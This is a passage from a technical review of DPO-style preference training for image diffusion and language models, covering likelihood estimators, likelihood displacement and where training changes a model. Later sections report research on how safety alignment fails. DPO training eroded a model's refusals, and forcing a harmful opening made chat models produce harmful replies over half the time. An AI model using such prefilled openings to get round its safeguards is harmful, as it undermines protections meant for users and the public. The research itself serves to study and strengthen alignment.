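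*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) derives the same correction for a ratio of two ELBOs. It notes that raising this ratio for a good sample either makes the sample more likely or narrows the gap between its log-probability and its ELBO, and that both are desirable. For a dispreferred picture, however, the loss can fall because the gap widens, even if the picture is as likely as before. Suppose the preferred picture's log-probability rises by 1 and its gap shrinks by 0.5, while the dispreferred picture's log-probability falls by 1 and its gap grows by 4. The difference between the changes in log-probability is 2, but the difference between the changes in ELBO is 6.5.

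Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025) call the gap "relatively small" in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, citing earlier work on diffusion likelihoods. But a gap that is small compared with an image's total log-probability can still be large for DPO. A gap of 0.01 for each of the 16,384 numbers in SD1.5's latent would add up to about 164. With β at 0.1, a common value for language models, a difference of 10 in log-probability shifts the argument of the logistic function by 1, and a 6% change in one image's gap would be enough to produce that difference.

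Some of the variance also cancels, because both models are given the same noisy picture and an unlucky draw affects their errors in much the same way, at least until the models have diverged. The remaining variance averages out over many training steps, but bias doesn't. In online reinforcement learning on images, Xue and colleagues compared four noise levels per picture with six. Both settings learned stably, and six gave a better final score. Diffusion models that generate text also require estimating an ELBO from a few random draws.

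The weight multiplies all four errors at a given noise level, so reweighting affects the result whenever training has changed the errors by different amounts at different levels. For flow matching, the weight that gives the bound is (1 − t)/t, so a constant weight counts low noise levels much less than the bound does.

The reweighted loss is still related to likelihood. *RoboFFT* (2026), another paper on robot control, cites a result by Kingma and Gao that denoising losses with monotonic weights are closely related to ELBOs. A constant weight meets this condition, because dividing it by the ELBO's weight gives t/(1 − t), which increases with the noise. Roughly, such a loss bounds the likelihood of noisy copies of the picture and gives less weight to fine detail.

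### Recovering the noise path by inversion

Diffusion-DPO introduces bias by replacing the model's own noise paths with the forward process, and some researchers have tried to undo this replacement. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a deterministic sampler called DDIM. Running DDIM backwards from a finished picture approximately recovers the noisy pictures the sampler would have passed through to produce that picture. Each backward step needs the network's prediction at a noise level that the process has not reached yet, so the method uses the prediction from the level below, which is accurate only if the steps are small.

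They also ran an ablation that trained both methods on one random noise level at a time, taken from either the forward process or the inverted path. The table also includes the original models and the full method, which trains on the whole inverted path. The aesthetic score is an automatic rating of visual appeal.

| | SD1.5 PickScore | SD1.5 aesthetic | SDXL PickScore | SDXL aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
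| Original model | 0.207 | 5.61 | 0.223 | 6.07 |
| Forward process, one level | 0.212 | 5.73 | 0.227 | 6.05 |
| Inversion, one level | 0.212 | 5.73 | 0.228 | 6.11 |
| Inversion, whole path | 0.212 | 5.74 | 0.232 | 6.24 |

The matched comparison gives little support to the paper's conclusion that the forward approximation causes non-negligible errors. Inversion added 0.001 to SDXL's PickScore and nothing to SD1.5's. Most of SDXL's gain came from using the whole path, which also averages over many more noise levels for each pair. With 20 inversion steps instead of 80, the full method's PickScore was only 0.228. More steps make the inversion more accurate but also add noise levels, so this comparison doesn't separate bias from variance either.

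Inversion-DPO changes the regression target as well as the path. Its published loss formula compares the trained model's noise prediction with the reference model's, whereas Diffusion-DPO compares each model's prediction with the true noise. Taken literally, the Inversion-DPO formula gives no gradient at the start of training, when the two models make the same predictions. The paper's diagram instead shows training to match the noise of the preferred picture. The small difference in the ablation may therefore not be due to the path alone.

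The paper also reports training more than twice as fast as Diffusion-DPO, but it measures speed in training steps, and inversion adds computation to each step. The ten participants in a study preferred Inversion-DPO's pictures to Diffusion-DPO's 72.67% of the time. Li, Liu and colleagues say it remains unclear how inversion errors affect training.

### Storing the noise that made each picture

If the model being trained also generates the training pictures, the noise each picture started from can be saved instead of reconstructed. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, with a method called PNAPO. They had two flow matching models, FLUX.1-dev and SD3-Medium, each generate two pictures for each of 20,000 prompts, and used HPSv2.1, an automatic preference model, to choose the better picture in each pair. During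 training, PNAPO mixes each picture with its own stored noise, whereas Diffusion-DPO draws fresh noise. Apart from this and a β that varies during training, the loss is the flow-matching form of Diffusion-DPO.

Storing the noise that each picture was generated from should give a tighter estimate. Diffusion-DPO has to approximate both the starting noise and the path from it to the picture. For the start, it draws random noise unrelated to the picture, although the model would have turned most such noise into a different picture. If the original noise is stored, only the path has to be approximated. This is easier because a flow matching model moves along a nearly straight line, so interpolating between the noise and the picture gives a good approximation.

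Lu and colleagues state this as an inequality in which the KL divergence from the model's true paths is never larger with stored noise than with the forward process. The divergence splits into one part for the starting noise and another for the remaining path, and storing the noise removes the first. But the second part is an average over starting noises, and the two methods average over different ones. The inequality holds if the straight line fits at least as well for the noise that really produced the pictures, which seems likely. The stored noise is also correct only for the original model, because the same noise leads to a different picture as training changes the model.

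Their ablation on FLUX.1-dev tests the stored noise separately from the varying β. This β depends on the difference between the two pictures' scores and falls during training.

| | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.95 | 30.50 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 |
| With stored noise | 23.06 | 31.08 |
| With varying β | 23.00 | 30.96 |
| With both | 23.19 | 31.71 |

PickScore here is on a scale 100 times larger than in the previous table, so the gain of 0.09 from stored noise is about the same as inversion's gain on SDXL. It looks larger next to the 0.02 that Diffusion-DPO added to the original model. HPSv2.1 scores rose more, but the same model also labelled the training pairs. The two changes work much better together than their separate effects would suggest.

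PNAPO took 35.2 GPU hours to train on FLUX.1-dev, compared with 422.4 for Diffusion-DPO, and 20.8 on SD3-Medium, compared with 249.6. Both are twelvefold reductions, but they reflect the whole method. The ablation includes only scores, so it is unknown how much of the reduction comes from stored noise.

### Varying the loss, the estimator and the sampler separately

*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of the question, and it uses online reinforcement learning. Choi, Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pictures the model generated during training, 24 for each prompt. The main reward was GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position.

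The study compared two ways of estimating a picture's likelihood. The trajectory estimator, used by the earlier method Flow-GRPO, adds up the log-probabilities of the random steps the sampler took. The ELBO estimator ignores those steps. It adds fresh noise to the finished picture and measures the denoising error, as Diffusion-DPO does. Unlike the trajectory estimator, which needs a random sampler, it works with any sampler.

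The study also varied the loss. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning loss for language models. EPG is a plain policy gradient, PEPG adds a penalty on large updates, and PAR fits the log-ratio of probabilities to the reward by regression. The theoretical optimum of the last three has the same form as DPO's.

| Loss | Estimator | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Trajectory | Random | 0.92 | 21.39 |
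| EPG | Trajectory | Random, with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 |
| EPG | ELBO | Random | 0.90 | 22.00 |
| EPG | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.77 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Random | 0.96 | 23.25 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.85 |
| PAR | ELBO | Random | 0.94 | 22.79 |
| PAR | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.97 |
| GRPO | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.94 | 22.45 |

The recommended combination, PEPG with the ELBO and a deterministic sampler, raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours. That makes it about 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT, another method that trains on finished pictures. The starting score of 0.24 is for the model without classifier-free guidance, which pushes each denoising step towards the prompt. With guidance, the model already scores 0.63 before this training. According to an appendix, the GenEval evaluations of all methods used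 guidance, which would make 0.63 the fairer starting point.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the ELBO-based estimator matters more than any other factor, including the loss, but the final scores don't show this. The only direct comparison of estimators used the EPG loss and a random sampler without guidance, and GenEval was 0.92 with the trajectory estimator and 0.90 with the ELBO. PickScore was better with the ELBO, but the ELBO run was also the only one that needed gradient clipping to stay stable. Switching the loss from EPG to PEPG, with the ELBO and the random sampler, raised GenEval by 0.06, though the PEPG run also made twice as many updates per round of sampling.

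The case for the ELBO is much stronger on speed. With a random sampler, it reached 0.95 about 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, and with a deterministic one, 4.68 times as fast. Most of the difference comes from the number of network evaluations per picture, which was about 40 for the random sampler and 10 for the deterministic one. The ELBO's largest benefit may therefore be that it allows a sampler that needs fewer evaluations.

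The estimator probably has some effect of its own. The study's trajectory-based EPG runs took about 750 GPU hours and reached only 0.93. Flow-GRPO took 423 hours, so the 1.24 speedup over it implies about 340 hours for the ELBO with a random sampler. The ELBO would then be about twice as fast as the trajectory-based estimator, but these runs may not have used the same loss.

Xue and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of variance. They prove that, apart from errors due to the sampler's finite steps, maximizing the probability of a sampling step amounts to ordinary denoising training with a slightly less noisy picture as the target, where normal training uses the clean picture. Both targets lead to the same optimum, but the noisy one has a higher variance. At noise level t, with a target at level s, the extra variance for each number in the latent is

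(1 − t)² s² / ( t² · [ t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)² ] )

For t = 0.5, this comes to 3.2 when s = 0.4 and about 18 when s = 0.475, a step a quarter of the size. The target based on the clean picture has an average variance of at most 4 at the same noise level. When Xue and colleagues trained small image models from scratch with such noisy targets, the models improved but took much longer to reach a given quality.

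Their own method also uses the denoising error, but an ELBO-based estimator like this evidently doesn't guarantee a good result, because much depends on the implementation. They report a GenEval score of 0.985, but when Choi and colleagues ran the method without guidance, it scored 0.89, below Flow-GRPO's 0.95.

### The weighting that gives the bound does worst

Choi and colleagues also compared three weightings of the denoising error, using PEPG and the deterministic sampler. The first, (1 − t)/t, gives the actual bound. The second is constant. The third is adaptive and multiplies the error by t, then divides the result by the error's current size. They tried each weighting with a single noise level per estimate and with all levels.

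Both versions with the bound's weight did badly, while the other four trained stably and scored well. Using one noise level gave about the same results as using all of them and takes less compute, so the team recommends using one. Xue and colleagues also found that weights of 1 or t worked better than the bound's, which they attribute to the difference between visual quality and likelihood.

With ten evenly spaced noise levels, the lowest accounts for nearly half of the bound's total weight. At that level the picture is almost clean, and the network can affect only fine detail. The bound's weight also failed when the estimate used every level, so high variance from drawing a single level cannot fully explain the failure.

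The estimator closest to the true bound was the worst of the six, which is hard to reconcile with the study's broader claim that the quality of the likelihood estimate is central. The estimators that worked are better described as good training signals than as accurate likelihoods. This result also means that Diffusion-DPO's constant weight, which looked like a flaw in the derivation, may well be an advantage.

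### Is the forward process the problem or the solution?

Li, Liu and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues blame the forward process for inaccurate estimates, while Choi and colleagues find that an estimator based on it works best. These results are compatible because they compare the forward process with different alternatives. It could be better than the probabilities of individual sampling steps and still be worse than an inverted path or stored noise. Xue and colleagues' proof doesn't settle the matter, because it relies on an assumption the critics dispute, that the forward process and the model's sampler produce the same pairs of neighbouring noisy pictures.

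Where the pictures come from could also matter. In online training, the model has just generated the pictures, and the likelihood ratio compares it with a recent copy of itself. The two are nearly identical, so their gaps should almost cancel. Offline DPO uses stored pairs, often from other models, and usually keeps the same reference model throughout, so the gaps have more time to change. If so, a more accurate path should help offline training more than online.

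The evidence for this is mixed. PNAPO's pairs came from the model itself, and stored noise still helped, although the pairs became outdated as training went on. SD1.5 fits the explanation less well. It trained on Pick-a-Pic, whose pictures come largely from other, better models, so the mismatch should have been large, yet inversion didn't improve PickScore. Xue and colleagues tested slightly outdated samples by generating pictures with a running average of the model and correcting for the difference. The results were only slightly worse than with fresh samples, but the outdated samples were never very old.

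A proper test would compare the forward process, inversion and stored noise on the same model, once with old pairs and once with fresh ones. None of these four papers does that, so the age and origin of the pictures remain a plausible explanation for part of the disagreement. The gains in the matched comparisons are small, at best about 0.1 on the larger PickScore scale, which suggests that the disagreement is small too.

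### Comparison with exact likelihoods

All of these experiments evaluate an estimator by the results of training with it. They show that the choice of estimator can reduce training compute severalfold, partly by allowing a faster sampler, and can slightly raise automatic scores. But there is no evidence in them that the estimators that train better are closer to the true log-probability, and the results on weighting suggest the opposite.

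*FlowCPO* (2026) gives the usual reason for not using exact likelihoods, which is that computing them means solving a differential equation for each picture, and this takes too much computation during training. But one could check the estimates outside training by taking a few hundred pairs, computing all four log-probabilities at several checkpoints, and comparing their difference of differences with the one from the denoising errors. The exact value is the likelihood under the deterministic sampler, while the ELBO bounds the likelihood under the random one, so the comparison would be complicated by the fact that these two likelihoods can differ when the denoiser is imperfect.

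No such comparison has been found so far for a preference-trained image model. How often denoising errors correctly rank the changes in likelihood of the two images in a pair is therefore unknown, as is whether they become less reliable as training continues. If a preferred image's denoising error rises during training, its likelihood may have fallen, but the error alone is not enough to establish that.

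## Likelihood displacement: when the preferred sample becomes less likely

Researchers first noticed in language models that preference training can lower the loss, as it should, while also lowering the average log-probability of the preferred answers in the training data. Razin and colleagues call this problem likelihood displacement. The equivalent in a diffusion model occurs when the preferred picture's denoising error rises above its level under the reference model, while the dispreferred picture's error rises even more.

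The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on how the gap between the two outputs changes:

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, log-probability (β = 0.1) | −20 → −22 | −21 → −30 | 0.693 → 0.403 |
| Image, denoising error (β̄ = 2500) | 0.100 → 0.101 | 0.120 → 0.123 | 0.693 → 0.007 |

In the text example, the preferred answer has become about 7 times less likely and the dispreferred one about 8,000 times less likely. The image loss falls much further, but only because β̄ scales a difference of 0.002 up to 5 inside the logistic function, compared with 0.7 in the text example. We therefore can't use the two losses to judge which model has degraded more.

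### Why similar answers lose probability together

The loss allows displacement, and in a language model, the last layer partly explains why training produces it. The network condenses the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the inner product of the two, which is large when they point in similar directions. If the token vectors stay fixed, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the dispreferred token's. This raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point in that direction.

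Suppose each vector had a single component measuring agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the embedding in the positive direction, because −1 − (−2) = +1. "Yes" also lies in that direction.

| | Never | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| After moving the embedding by 1 | 1% | 53% | 46% |
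| After moving it by 2 | 0.1% | 13% | 86% |

The loss falls because "No" goes from 17 times as likely as "Never" to about 126 times as likely. But the two words have similar meanings, and subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes most of what they share.

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, whose vectors have thousands of components, when they trained on one-word responses. After they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39. The tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never" as well as other spellings of "sure". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the outputs that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

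For longer answers, their analysis leads to a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Add up the hidden embeddings along the preferred answer to get H_w, and along the dispreferred answer to get H_l. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A high CHES score predicts that the preferred answer will lose probability. To test this, the team trained separate models on 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback, a standard set of AI-rated answers, chosen at five levels of the score. Preferred answers gained log-probability when the score was low and lost more of it as the score rose. Two simpler measures of similarity, based on shared wording and on final hidden embeddings, didn't predict displacement. CHES partly reflects length, since the dispreferred answer in a high-scoring pair is often longer than the preferred one.

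Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training on many examples or tokens at once, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. But displacement also occurred when models were trained on a single prompt with one-word answers, which makes the first two explanations unlikely, and in models that had skipped the fine-tuning. None of these factors is necessary for displacement, though they may still make it worse. Experiments have linked larger training sets to more displacement.

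### How a model trained to refuse stopped refusing

The clearest case of harm is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the prompts used in training, with a similar drop on held-out prompts. Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller chat model, went from 80.5% to 54.8%. For each unsafe prompt, Razin and colleagues had the model write two replies, and a judge model classified each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties.

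Because both models already refused most of the time, over 70% of the prompts produced two refusals. Most of the training therefore taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Probability moved away from refusals in general, and some of it went to compliant replies. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant replies, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the pairs.

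Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. This worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred reply, which only prevented the drop. However, low-scoring pairs also more often contained one refusal and one compliant reply, and these are the pairs that teach a model to refuse. The improvement may therefore come from more relevant data as well as less displacement.

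### Displacement without damage

Displacement can also be severe without much visible harm. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduced it by multiplying the dispreferred answer's implicit reward by a factor f slightly below 1, which weakens the downward push on that answer. With f = 0.95, the trained model's perplexity on preferred answers from the UltraFeedback test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after plain DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so plain DPO left the tokens of those answers about four times less likely on average. Yet neither of the two trained models scored higher with f = 0.95 than with plain DPO on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability. Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.51 with plain DPO, while Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with both.

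Other settings did help somewhat. Llama reached 6.74 with f = 0.9, and Qwen reached 7.04 when f rose gradually from 0.95 to 1. Lower values increased the preferred answers' probability further but made the model worse at ranking the two answers, and at f = 0.5 both models scored well below plain DPO. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift beats DPO in direct comparisons. But the judge saw the reference answer and rewarded closeness to it, which favors a method that keeps reference answers likely.

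Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Differential Information* that displacement can even be useful. In their account, the preferred answers usually lie near the peaks of the reference model's distribution. Learning to follow instructions well means balancing many aims and styles, which spreads probability over a wider range of answers. This lowers the peaks, so the preferred answers become less likely. Factual questions have few right answers, so learning to answer them requires concentrating probability instead.

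Won and colleagues tested this with a variant of DPO that raises the preferred answer's log-probability while lowering the rejected answer's or keeping it from rising. On Mistral-7B, the variant scored lower than standard DPO on two instruction-following tests at every β they tried, with one exception, but it scored higher on a group of eight question-answering benchmarks. Gemma-2-9B showed similar trends. The result fits the theory, but the variant also changes the updates in other ways. The link between spreading and displacement rests on a qualitative argument and on entropy estimates that they acknowledge can be unstable.

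Some displacement is correct for a simpler reason. A preferred sample is better than its partner, but the model may be able to produce a better answer than either. Suppose three answers are equally likely and have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and let β be 1. At DPO's theoretical optimum, which reweights outputs by exp(r/β), their probabilities are 4%, 11% and 84%. If the training data contained only the first two, the answer with reward 1 would be preferred, yet its probability should still fall from 33% to 11%. Displacement is dangerous because the loss does not control where the probability goes, and in the refusal experiment it went to worse answers.

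### Both errors rise in Stable Diffusion 1.5

Fu and colleagues looked for the same effect in SD1.5. During Diffusion-DPO training, they tracked the denoising errors of the preferred and rejected pictures relative to the frozen reference model's. The gap between the two widened as intended, but both errors went up. Automatic scores for the generated pictures improved early in training, then levelled off or fell, and the pictures became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts. The preferred picture's error also drifted upwards with DMPO, so the logistic loss isn't the only one with this problem.

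Their explanation takes one line of calculus. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two denoising errors with respect to the network's weights. Apart from the common logistic factor, a small step of size η changes the weights by −η(g_w − λ·g_l), where λ is 1 in Diffusion-DPO. To first order, the preferred picture's error changes by

−η · ( ‖g_w‖² − λ · g_w·g_l )

The preferred picture's error falls if this is negative. It rises if λ · g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², which happens when the gradients point in similar directions and the dispreferred picture's gradient is long enough. Say g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Then g_w·g_l is 1.6, and with λ = 1 the preferred picture's error rises by 0.6η. The dispreferred picture's error rises by 2.4η, so the gap still widens. In this example, any λ up to 0.625 would keep the preferred picture's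 error from rising.

Diffusion-SDPO recalculates λ at every step to stay within this limit. Comparing gradients over all the weights increased training time by about 72%, so the method instead compares the errors in the network's two predictions and shrinks the result by a safety margin. This makes the guarantee approximate in practice, and even the exact version holds only for small steps.

| | SD1.5 PickScore | SD1.5 HPSv2 | SDXL PickScore | SDXL HPSv2 |
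|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 0.2290 | 0.2900 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred pictures only | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 0.2228 | 0.2883 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.2288 | 0.2927 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 0.2308 | 0.2938 |

On SD1.5, the safeguard brings Diffusion-DPO roughly level with plain fine-tuning on the preferred pictures. This is unsurprising because the safety margin of 0.9 cuts the dispreferred picture's influence to a tenth when the two prediction errors are identical. The safeguard also helps slightly on SDXL, which is again the stricter test. On Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.2986 to 0.2997 with DPO and to 0.3082 with the safeguard.

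A remedy from language models partly worked for diffusion models. DPOP, which modifies DPO to protect the preferred answer, raised SD1.5's HPSv2 score to 0.2780, about halfway between Diffusion-DPO's score and the safeguard's.

### One condition for both kinds of model

The gradient argument also applies to language models. With negative log-probabilities in place of the two denoising errors and λ = 1, a preferred text becomes less likely when g_w·g_l − ‖g_w‖² is positive. CHES has the same form but uses sums of hidden embeddings instead of gradients. The factor f in DPO-Shift has the same role as λ.

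Yang and colleagues measured the inner product for text. In 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs, the two answers' gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, so pushing the dispreferred answer down also pushed the preferred one down. Displacement at a single step on one pair requires this, but it also requires the downward push to outweigh the preferred answer's own upward push. When they set f to 1.05, which strengthens the downward push, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

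The condition also implies that similarity alone isn't enough to make the preferred output less likely. UltraFeedback includes a pair in which both answers are "Female." Their gradients are identical and cancel, so training on the pair with DPO doesn't change the model. Displacement comes from similar pairs in which the dispreferred output has the larger gradient. In text, a longer dispreferred answer can have a larger gradient because it contributes more terms to the sum. Two images of the same size have the same number of terms, so a larger gradient must come from something else, such as the model denoising one of them badly.

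### The kernel analysis of video models

Xu, Kai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Margin*, extended the analysis from the training pair to any other sample. After one training step on a pair, the log-probability of a denoising step for some sample x changes roughly in proportion to

β(1 − a) · G(x) · [ K(x, x_w)·G(x_w) − K(x, x_l)·G(x_l) ]

G is the model's remaining prediction error, scaled by the variance. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a weight change that alters the prediction for one input also alters it for another. The factor 1 − a shrinks as the gap in implicit reward between the two samples (the reward margin) grows. If x is the preferred video, the second term is how much pushing down the dispreferred video's likelihood also pushes down the preferred one's, and this effect is strong when the two videos are similar under the kernel.

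The paper derives two failure modes from this. With a small margin, the updates for the two videos are nearly the same, so suppressing the rejected video also suppresses the preferred one. This matches the gradient condition above. With a large margin, the gradient vanishes and the preferred video stops improving, which is the early-stopping problem that *Linear-DPO* describes. This second case is displacement only in a loose sense, because the preferred video's probability doesn't fall.

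The main evidence for the small-margin case is that pairs with small margins also tend to have small differences between their two updates. But the margin is the sum of all such differences so far, so some correlation is inevitable. All margins also start at zero, however different the videos are, so a small margin can mean either that two videos are hard to tell apart or that training has barely begun.

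In VideoCrafter2, a text-to-video model, DPO training lowered the probabilities of the denoising steps for both the preferred and the rejected video, but the trained model still scored higher than the original on every metric in the paper. Its motion quality score rose from 0.50 to 0.70, and its HPSv2 score rose from 0.206 to 0.233. The paper's own method, PG-DPO, kept the preferred video's probability rising and reached 0.99 on motion quality and 0.249 on HPSv2. Displacement seems to have accompanied a smaller gain here, rather than a loss. The motion score comes from VideoAlign, which was also used to choose the training pairs. This could inflate the motion results, but the HPSv2 scores rank the three models in the same order.

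PG-DPO is meant to weaken the dispreferred video's influence when the margin is small and to add a separate push for the preferred video when the margin is large. However, the published weights divide the margin by the dispreferred video's implicit reward. Successful training should make that reward negative, and the formulas then do the opposite of what the text describes. If the code follows the formulas, the good results don't confirm the paper's explanation of why the method works.

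### Leaving the circle

Neither of these studies shows where the lost probability goes. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this visible by training a small diffusion model on points from a circle in a 32-dimensional space. The circle stands for natural images, which occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. The researchers then took one random point from each half of the circle, marked the one on the right as preferred, and trained the model with DPO.

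The generated points moved to the right, as intended, but many also left the circle. Two other preference methods had the same problem. Only one of the 32 directions in which a point can move keeps it on the circle, but squared error treats all 32 alike. In the paper's terms, DPO restricts harmless changes along the circle too much and harmful changes away from it too little.

The proposed remedy, APO, measures how sharply the reference model's noise prediction responds to small changes in the noisy picture. It counts errors more heavily in the sensitive directions, which tend to lead away from realistic images. In the toy model, APO kept the points on the circle. In a study on SDXL, 40 people rated pictures from the original model, DPO and APO, and preferred APO for realism in 78% of comparisons.

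For SD1.5 and SDXL, the paper also tracked the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs. FID generally rose during DPO training, but with APO on SD1.5 it fell from about 20 to 16.65. A rising FID doesn't prove that pictures are becoming defective, since people may prefer pictures that look less like ordinary photographs. But FID also rose with Diffusion-SDPO, which is designed to stop the preferred picture's error from rising. Preventing that rise, at least approximately, evidently doesn't stop the overall distribution of pictures from shifting.

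### Does lost probability have to go somewhere?

Displacement may mean something different in diffusion models than in language models. If two texts become less likely under a language model, other texts must become more likely by the same total amount, but a diffusion model's denoising errors, and the ELBOs calculated from them, can get worse for every image at once.

The second half of this argument is correct. A model that can produce only four pictures might give each a probability of 0.25 and an ELBO that is 0.1 below its log-probability. If training leaves the probabilities alone but widens every gap to 1.1, each ELBO drops from −1.49 to −2.49, although the model produces the same pictures as often as before. The exponentials of the four ELBOs add up to 0.90 before training and 0.33 after it, and no other picture gains the difference.

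However, a diffusion model also has a probability distribution over pictures, and its total is always one. If both pictures in a pair become less likely, other pictures become more likely, just as in text. Researchers can measure this change more directly in text, where a fall in log-probability means the model is less likely to produce that text. A rise in a picture's denoising error may reflect a lower likelihood, a looser bound, or a change at noise levels that barely affect the bound.

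Even for text, the conservation rule is of limited help in finding where the lost probability went. Researchers can list every token that gained when answers are one word long, but over a few hundred tokens the lost probability can spread across more texts than anyone could list. The only practical way to find it then is to generate samples, as with images.

Some worsening is also unavoidable in both kinds of model if the training pairs come from the reference model. The average log-probability of the reference model's own outputs falls during training by exactly KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ), which is positive if the model changes at all. The preferred answers can still gain, but only if the dispreferred ones lose more than the preferred ones gain. Similarly, if the reference model is the best possible denoiser for a set of pictures, any change to its predictions raises the average error on that set by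 the mean squared size of the change.

Many of SD1.5's training pictures came from better models, so it had room to learn to denoise them better. With the safeguard in place, Fu and colleagues saw the error fall on both the preferred and the dispreferred pictures. This means the rise under Diffusion-DPO was not an inevitable result of changing the model, so it is more worrying than the same rise would be in a model trained on its own pictures.

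A rise in both errors suggests that the network has become worse at denoising pictures of this kind. A useful check would be to measure the error on a third set of pictures not used in training. If the error also rises there, the denoiser has probably deteriorated in general. If it rises only for pictures resembling the dispreferred ones, the effect is more local. Neither result would show what the model now generates instead, so the samples still need inspection.

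### Wrong answers and distorted pictures

The visible damage does differ between the two kinds of model. A language model always builds its output from a fixed vocabulary, so the result can be a fluent reply with the opposite meaning, as in the refusal experiment. A diffusion model predicts continuous values, so its predictions can also drift to values that don't correspond to any realistic picture. Examples include the oversaturated colours and texture artifacts in SD1.5 and the points that left the circle.

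The contrast isn't absolute, since DPO-Shift with too large a factor made a language model's output unreadable. But it affects how easily people notice the problem, because distortion in a picture is obvious, while fluency tests may not reveal that a language model has stopped refusing requests.

An image model could also be damaged in the less visible way. Suppose developers train it to avoid violent pictures, but in most training pairs both pictures are already harmless. The gradient condition applies to those pairs as it does to pairs of refusals, so training could make harmless pictures in general less likely. Fu, Xu, Wang and their colleagues measured picture quality, prompt match and human preference, but none tested whether a model trained this way starts producing the pictures it was supposed to avoid.

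## Where the change lands: token positions, noise levels and guidance

A preference loss evaluates a whole answer or picture, but a model produces it in many steps, and training may change some steps much more than others. These steps are token positions in a language model and noise levels in a diffusion model.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared a Llama 2 chat model and a Gemma chat model with their base models. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. The KL divergence between each chat model's next-token predictions and its base model's was far higher at the first few tokens of these answers than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models did. They call this shallow safety alignment.

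Changing the opening of a reply is enough to make a model look safe, because base models have already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Forcing the Llama base model, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Forcing the chat models to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer raised their share of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%.

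Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for continuing one. Training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals extended the change to later tokens and made the model more robust to several attacks.

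This comparison covers everything that happened between the base model and the chat model, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures this effect more directly. It compares how strongly standard DPO and a version that presents the training data in stages suppress the tokens of 200 unsafe answers, up to position 128. Staged training suppressed them about three times as much in total. At positions 20 to 100, its average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. Standard DPO therefore affects tokens beyond the opening, though less strongly than staged training, and how shallow the change is depends partly on how developers organize the training. Lower probability for unsafe tokens doesn't necessarily mean that refusals replace them, but the staged models also resisted forced openings better.

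A model may also detect harm deep into an answer without refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the model's hidden state there. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart as the response got longer. The hidden states at the generated tokens gave a much weaker signal. This suggests that the information needed for a refusal persists throughout the response but influences the next token mainly near the start.

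### What DPO changes inside a language model

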